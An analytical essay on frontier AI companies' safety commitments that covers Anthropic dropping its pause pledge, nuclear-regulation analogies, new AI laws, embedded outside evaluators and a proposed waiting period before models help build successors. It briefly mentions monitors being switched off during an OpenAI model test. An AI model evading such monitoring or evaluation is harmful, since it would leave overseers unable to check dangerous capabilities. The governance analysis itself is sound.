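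Anthropic's published notes fit this account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the lower threshold and kept one close to the higher.

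Pressure of this sort mostly makes reassuring results less reliable. Suppose five of a company's ten models are dangerous enough to have crossed a threshold. Honest assessors with imperfect tests might flag four of those five and one of the harmless models. One of the five models they clear would then be dangerous, or 20%. If pressure leads them to flag only the most obvious case, they clear nine models, and four of those are dangerous, or 44%. The company still sometimes reports that a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders should have much less faith in its reports that a model hasn't.

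Events in the autumn of 2026 give Karnofsky some support. Anthropic stated that it had crossed the new threshold for AI research, which was close to the higher of the old ones. That statement might have committed the company to a long halt under the old policy, but the company made it under the new one, when the consequences were much smaller. But METR had also been examining the evidence by then, so Anthropic may have conceded the point partly because outsiders were about to challenge it.

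Making it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed this threshold doesn't remove every problem with the threshold. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. Under the second revision, the threshold does not count as crossed if AI is making research much faster but other factors are slowing it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but the company was still deciding what would count as crossing the threshold when its models were close to it.

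Removing the trigger also carries a risk. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear line that forces a halt, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another critic, whom Mowshowitz cites, drew a different conclusion from Karnofsky's evidence and argued that self-regulation has failed if a company can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would make it pause. A company could respond by having outsiders do the measuring while keeping its commitment to pause. Anthropic moved towards outside review but gave up that commitment.

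### Goals within reach

The third argument is that people don't work hard towards goals they consider impossible. Karnofsky saw this happen when Anthropic's staff turned from the ASL-3 safeguards to the far more demanding ASL-4 ones. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he would do better trying to beat his own record than the world record. For the Roadmap, his team asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible, and also asked when Anthropic might regret promising it.

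One early result is encouraging. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. It was only moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison. By April, Anthropic had also completed two easier goals, which were to start some research projects and write an internal report.

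Mowshowitz replies that the fear of looking bad is a much weaker motive than the fear of having to stop. Karnofsky partly concedes this. He says people inside Anthropic argued about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, and he calls it an open question. In his experience, the old policy got most of its force from everyone knowing that the leadership supported a goal, and staff never really put that goal ahead of everything else.

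Both could be right, because they are talking about different goals. Embarrassment and performance reviews may be enough to get a filter tested. They are less likely to get a company to spend a year and billions of dollars protecting its weights from a hostile state, and a company that picks only achievable goals will leave that one out. Anthropic's version of the Roadmap includes research into stronger security but doesn't promise to reach the level Anthropic recommends for the industry. It is useful that people can now see this gap, but nothing obliges Anthropic to close it.

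### A mistaken rule and a broken promise

Karnofsky argues that a rule written years in advance may turn out to be wrong and prevent people from doing something better. It can also take up the time of the staff who care most about safety. People who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He concludes that good commitments are harder to write than he had thought, and that readers should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable.

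Some of his strongest critics agree with him about the old rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims and thought it was right to abandon it. But he and Mowshowitz object that people had relied on the rule. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses was bound to the mast. When a critic complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

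Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said Anthropic had benefited from this impression. He said the company and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about AI, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. He added that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when circumstances turn unfavourable. If Anthropic's promise applied only while it was easy to keep, it never restricted the company.

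Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded much of this. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He disagreed about the effect on regulation. He thought companies were testing whether such commitments worked before governments imposed them, and that it was better to discover their faults in a voluntary policy than in a law.

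Karnofsky says he never regarded the policy as ironclad, and complains that people treated it as a "sacred cow". Mowshowitz answers that this reaction was the only thing enforcing it. No court would have punished Anthropic for dropping its promise, so the only penalty was the anger of people who had believed it. If they had not objected, there would have been even less reason to trust the next promise.

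Contract law suggests that a company can be right to break a commitment and still owe something to the people who relied on it. A builder who finds that a job will cost ten times the agreed price may do better to break the contract than to finish, but he still has to compensate the customer. Similarly, Anthropic may have been right to drop the pause commitment and still owe something to people who took jobs there, or softened their criticism, because of it. There is no obvious way to compensate them. The closest substitute may be to accept a restriction that is harder to remove, but the Roadmap, which is nonbinding, is not such a restriction.

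Anthropic deserves some credit for its timing. It changed the policy before a model had clearly crossed one of the higher thresholds, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025. He didn't want to wait until the escape clause applied, because he feared that using it at the last moment would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient without alarming anyone. The year of deliberation also makes it less likely that Anthropic was reacting to one disappointing test. But its leaders already thought their models might cross the higher thresholds within two years, so they knew fairly well how the old rule would constrain them.

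Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the website of the research organisation GovAI, had mixed views on Anthropic dropping its pause commitment. They first reacted badly, mainly because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because a company relying on the clause would always have a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

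Their main remaining worry is that other developers will copy the loosening but not the new reports. Karnofsky thinks there is little to lose, since he doesn't believe any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. OpenAI's framework probably helped cause its pause on some Astra work in August 2026, which is weak evidence against him. But OpenAI released a version of the model within a month, so Karnofsky could reply that the pause wasn't long.

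### How much freedom should a rule leave?

Both sides accept that a company will later know more but also be more tempted. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos worked out the best rule for that situation. They imagined a person who will have to divide some money between spending and saving. When the time comes, he will learn how badly he needs the money, for example because he has fallen ill. He will also want to spend more than he would have approved of beforehand, and nobody else will be able to tell a real need from an excuse.

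A fixed budget would ignore his illness, and complete freedom would let him overspend every time. Amador and his colleagues found that, under a fairly broad condition, the best rule is a minimum amount of saving. He can choose to save more but never less, whatever reason he gives. The rule will occasionally be too strict, when he really is desperate, but he accepts this because he would also claim to be desperate on many occasions when he wasn't.

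Suppose, for example, that the right delay before releasing a new model is equally likely to be any length between 6 and 16 weeks. The company will learn the right length once it has tested the model, but when it decides how long to wait, it will be tempted to wait two weeks less than it should. Suppose also that the harm from a mistake equals the square of the error in weeks, so a four-week error is four times as bad as a two-week error.

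| Rule | What the company does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always waits two weeks too few | 4.0 |
| Fixed delay of 11 weeks | Ignores what it has learned | 8.3 |
| Minimum delay of 8 weeks | Waits 8 weeks, or longer if it still wants to after giving in to temptation | 2.9 |

The fixed delay is the worst of the three, which supports Karnofsky's complaint about rigid rules. But the minimum delay beats having no rule, so the possibility of learning something useful doesn't justify complete freedom. A company that expects stronger temptation should leave itself less freedom. If temptation made the company want to wait five weeks less than it should, the best minimum would be 11 weeks. The company would then never choose to wait longer, so the delay would in practice be fixed.

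The result depends on assumptions that fit AI developers to varying degrees. It assumes that the person who sets the rule knows roughly how tempted he will be and how much the right answer may vary, but Anthropic's experience suggests that companies are poor at predicting both. He must also want the right thing when he sets the rule and be unable to remove it later, whereas a company's board can amend its safety policy. Finally, the result assumes that he has no competitors. A minimum delay that is best for a company without rivals could be too long if a rival of the third kind uses the time to overtake it.

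A better rule is possible if outsiders can verify what the decider has learned. The saver could be allowed to spend more whenever a doctor confirmed that he was ill. Similarly, an escape clause does less harm if it depends on something outsiders can check, such as a competitor's release of a model without filters, than if it depends on the company's private opinion of the competitor's plans. OpenAI's clause partly meets this standard, since OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, but no outsider has to verify OpenAI's conclusion.

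Version 3.0 sets a minimum for Anthropic's safeguards, as recommended, but no limit on the risk that remains. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and it may add more. Safeguards that make one model reasonably safe will leave a much more capable model dangerous, so the rule lets Anthropic accept more risk as its models improve. A limit in the spirit of the economists' result would restrain the company most when it claims to have the strongest reasons for taking a large risk, but version 3.0 mainly requires explanations and approvals at that point.

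The distinction between learning and temptation also helps in judging whether a company should loosen a rule. Anthropic learned that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that reaching a high standard of security would take much longer than the time it had. Companies seem to have underestimated both problems in their 2023 policies, so these are good reasons to revise a rule. Pressure from competitors is a weaker reason, because METR and Anthropic had written about it from the start. A rule meant to resist an expected pressure should not lapse merely because the pressure arrives. The change in political climate falls somewhere in between. The climate was much friendlier to regulation in 2023, but Karnofsky himself says that the change was no longer news by 2026.

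A company with a good reason to change one part of a rule should leave the rest alone. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also dropped version 2.2's requirement to make an affirmative case on misaligned goals once a model could do a junior researcher's work, even though it was already writing similar reports voluntarily and still recommends that the whole industry make such arguments. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. The competition argument is about long, expensive pauses, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out these less demanding promises.

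## What makes a written commitment hold?

Every nuclear power plant in the United States operates under written technical specifications that set out when it must shut down, and operators do shut reactors down because of them. The specifications are part of the plant's operating licence. The company applying for the licence proposes the text, much as an AI developer drafts its own safety policy, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve it.

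### How a reactor's limits work

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, lists what a nuclear reactor's technical specifications must contain. They must include safety limits, which cap quantities such as the pressure of the cooling water. At many US reactors, the pressure limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch. If the pressure exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and look for the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC agrees.

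The specifications also list the equipment that must be working. A reactor usually has two diesel generators to run its safety equipment if the grid fails. If one breaks down, a common rule gives the staff 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they must stop the nuclear reaction within six hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36. The plant could keep making electricity with one generator, and usually nothing bad would happen. The standard specifications even cover faults that their writers didn't foresee. If none of the listed responses fits, the staff have one hour to start shutting down.

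In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets staff depart from the specifications when they need to act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would protect it as well. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The NRC examines and licenses these operators individually, so their own careers are at stake. The plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour. Competition from another plant is not grounds for using this exception, whereas the escape clauses in AI policies are mostly about what rivals do.

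The system has failed at least once in a way that should worry anyone who wants to copy it. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of December. The plant's specifications allowed no leak through that part of the reactor. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refuelled in the spring, and the NRC compromised on a mid-February shutdown. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water.

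The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch because they faced the same demand the night before. The rule against leaks was clear, but nobody could tell whether the plant was violating it without shutting down the reactor to inspect it.

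AI developers lack most of what makes these limits workable. Reactor engineers know which quantities matter and can measure many of them continuously, while testers examine AI models only occasionally and disagree about what the results mean. Shutting down a reactor brings it to a state that engineers understand well, whereas halting a training run keeps the model from improving but doesn't prevent thieves from stealing its weights. Nobody needs a federal licence to train a model, so regulators have no licence to revoke. A reactor's owner may lose around a million dollars a day in sales during a shutdown, but every competing reactor operates under the same kind of limits, so the owner doesn't fall behind a plant that ignores them.

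### Triggers, defaults and deciders

The reactor rules combine six features: a trigger that someone else can check, a default of stopping, a decision-maker who doesn't gain from continuing, a delay before amendments take effect, disclosure of every departure from the rules, and consequences for breaking them. AI policies have some of these features, usually in a weaker form.

An NRC inspector can check a pressure reading, but an outsider checking whether a model "significantly" helps beginners make a weapon has to run tests and then argue about what "significantly" means. A few AI rules do use quantities that outsiders could verify. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used effective compute to help decide when a model needed full testing, and California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These numbers measure scale, though, and a company that finds a way to train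 a dangerous model with less compute can stay under them. The alternative is to give outsiders enough information to judge whether a model's help is significant.

If a policy makes stopping the default, work stops when people disagree or run out of time. The burden of proof in version 2.2 worked this way, and so does OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. Such a default fails when stopping is so disruptive that people avoid admitting the rule applies. Nuclear plant staff who have three days to fix a generator have a reason to call a doubtful one "operable", and Karnofsky felt a similar pressure at Anthropic. The nuclear rules reduce this pressure by giving staff who report a broken generator those three days to repair it before the plant loses any electricity production. By contrast, a company that admitted crossing one of the higher thresholds under version 2.2 might have had to stop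 for years.

The most independent decision-maker in Anthropic's current policy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it has a vote only when Anthropic cites competitors as a reason to proceed. Williams and Freund list two other outside checks. An external reviewer assesses each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and an external reviewer must also examine a risk report if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the published version.

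Anthropic's board is in a harder position than the Trust. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. A board that voted for a long pause would still have to pay for the idle machines. But removing the financial stake isn't enough. The NRC earned nothing from Davis-Besse's electricity and still gave weight to the owner's costs.

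### Amendments, departures and penalties

A nuclear plant that wants to loosen a limit must apply to the NRC, which normally gives the public 30 days to comment. Anthropic has to publish a change before it takes effect, but its policy sets no minimum interval. If loosened rules took effect only after 90 days, the narrower security standard that Anthropic published on 14 May 2025 would have applied from 12 August, and Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the old one. A delay like this can leave a company bound by a rule that everyone knows is wrong, so it makes sense to delay only looser rules and let stricter ones apply at once. Even then, a company that expects trouble meeting a rule can loosen it far enough in advance.

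People can overlook a change that a company has technically disclosed. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3, but it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having fully defined them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic hadn't flagged the removal of this promise in the policy's main version history, although it had discussed the removal in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed early-warning tests.

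A better practice is to list each promise a new text removes and the reason for removing it. METR (2026) did something like this with its own work. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it published both its original review and its updated one, with an appendix on how they differed.

Voluntary policies almost entirely lack the remaining feature, a penalty for breach. An AI company that breaks its own policy mostly risks its reputation. The NRC, by contrast, can fine a plant's owner more than $300,000 a day for each violation, order the plant to close or revoke its licence. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine over Davis-Besse and later agreed to a $28 million settlement with prosecutors.

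Penalties deter only if they are large compared with what a company gains by breaking the rule. If releasing a model early is worth $200 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, a fine has to exceed $1 billion to make the release unprofitable. The opinion piece in Common Dreams adds that insurance, bonds and lawsuits work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a large enough catastrophe. A penalty can therefore work only if it applies when a company skips a precaution, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

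### What the law now adds

Several legislatures have made parts of these voluntary policies legally binding. A law can require a company to have a policy, to follow that policy, or to reach a level of safety that someone else has set. Legislators have mostly required only the first two.

| Law | In force | Must have a policy? | Must follow it? | Must reach a set level of safety? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
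| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Only companies that sign the Code of Practice | Signatories commit to it | Must reduce serious risks, but to no fixed level | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

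SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety framework must cover catastrophic risk, and they must review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons, so the explanation can come after the change. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes' sales for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

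New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act follows California's approach, and under it developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

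Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper saw the influence of the California, New York and Illinois laws in a federal draft published in June 2026. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

The European rules come closest to requiring a level of safety. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead only if the risk meets them. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The European Commission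 can challenge the standard a company sets for itself, demand information, fine the company or order its model off the market.

The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors of the June draft introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework, if followed, is good enough. The article warns that few organisations will qualify, and that the queue for an assessor could shut out small companies as effectively as a ban. The bill would require this assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so the concern is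 mostly that Congress might later extend it to smaller ones.

### Does liability make policies vaguer?

If a law requires companies to follow their own safety policies but sets no minimum for what those policies must contain, developers that make specific promises face more legal risk than those that make vague ones. A developer that writes "we will delete the weights" can break the law by keeping them, whereas "we will consider appropriate steps" is a promise that is almost impossible to break.

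Vague wording has already served as a defence. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for models rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

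Anthropic keeps its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary safety policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". This separation means California can't enforce a promise as part of the company's framework if the promise appears only in the voluntary document.

There is less evidence that liability weakened Anthropic's promises. In February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53, Karnofsky began pressing to drop the commitment to pause, and his reasons were competition and unworkable rules. The legal text is also broader in places than the voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyberattacks, while the compliance framework covers all three. Vague policies also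 existed before the law, as xAI's 2025 policy shows. Anthropic's case does show that a company can keep its boldest promises out of a regulator's reach by putting them in another document. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a single document, but companies might then delete those promises altogether.

### Evaluators inside the company

All these rules depend on someone knowing what happens inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October 2026, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without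 revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has planned three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in that tier with a review of the weapons chapter in the August risk report.

Embedded evaluators can catch things that outside testers would miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. For example, an evaluator working alongside the team might have discovered that the monitors were off during OpenAI's July test, which a tester who received only the finished model could not have done.

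Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams whose staff rotate. Bank examiners also report to an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR can publish its findings but can't make Anthropic stop.

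How evaluators are paid and chosen can also compromise their independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but Anthropic will pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. But the company still chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

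The terms of access matter as much as the number of evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. Their fear is reasonable, since the details that show how dangerous a model is are often the ones competitors most want to see. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promises to describe the limits of its access in its report, so readers will at least know how much it couldn't check.

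OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In October, when METR's team moved in, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan. By December, Mowshowitz judged that both companies were doing something useful but falling short of the employee-like access they had promised.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

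The accord makes outside review a normal expectation, even for companies that had done little of it. Of the six features, it helps most with the decider, because the auditor's reports must go to directors outside management. But it doesn't set a danger level at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The signatories will meet to agree on standards. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

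### A compulsory wait

Amodei wants Congress to go beyond the accord. His 30 November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing that could block a release, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a better one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction.

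A waiting period has an unusually good trigger, because an embedded evaluator could look up when training finished and when researchers first used the model. Defining what the wait covers is harder. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own wait, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

Critics have mostly attacked the length of the wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds 14 days almost laughably short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. If all progress stops during each wait, six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and six of 90 days come to about a year and a half.

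AI research wouldn't stop during a waiting period, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The figures depend on speculative assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but the reasoning is sound whatever the exact numbers.

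Besides causing delay, the 60-day wait would give people time to study a model before it helps design its successor. For that purpose, what happens when the wait ends matters more than its length. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait under Amodei's plan. Otherwise, the developer could go ahead even if nobody had worked out whether the model was safe. By contrast, a nuclear reactor that has exceeded a safety limit stays shut until the NRC permits it to restart.

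In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that the agency wouldn't know when to refuse approval, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Case-by-case approval, they argue, could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

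Industry's complaint is almost the opposite. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, told readers that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. The nuclear record gives some support to his worry about officials, though at Davis-Besse the problem was that the regulator was too lenient with a large company rather than too powerful.

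Foreign competition limits how long US companies could delay on their own. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a four-month delay would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. He would offset this by tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will back it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing them into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

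Such a bill would have to specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear when the wait ends, as it has been for Anthropic's tests related to biological weapons. If the developer may then proceed, the law delays it by a few months. If the developer needs permission and the agency refuses until it has good evidence, the halt could last for years, which is close to what Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want. Their own bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules, and ban superintelligence permanently.
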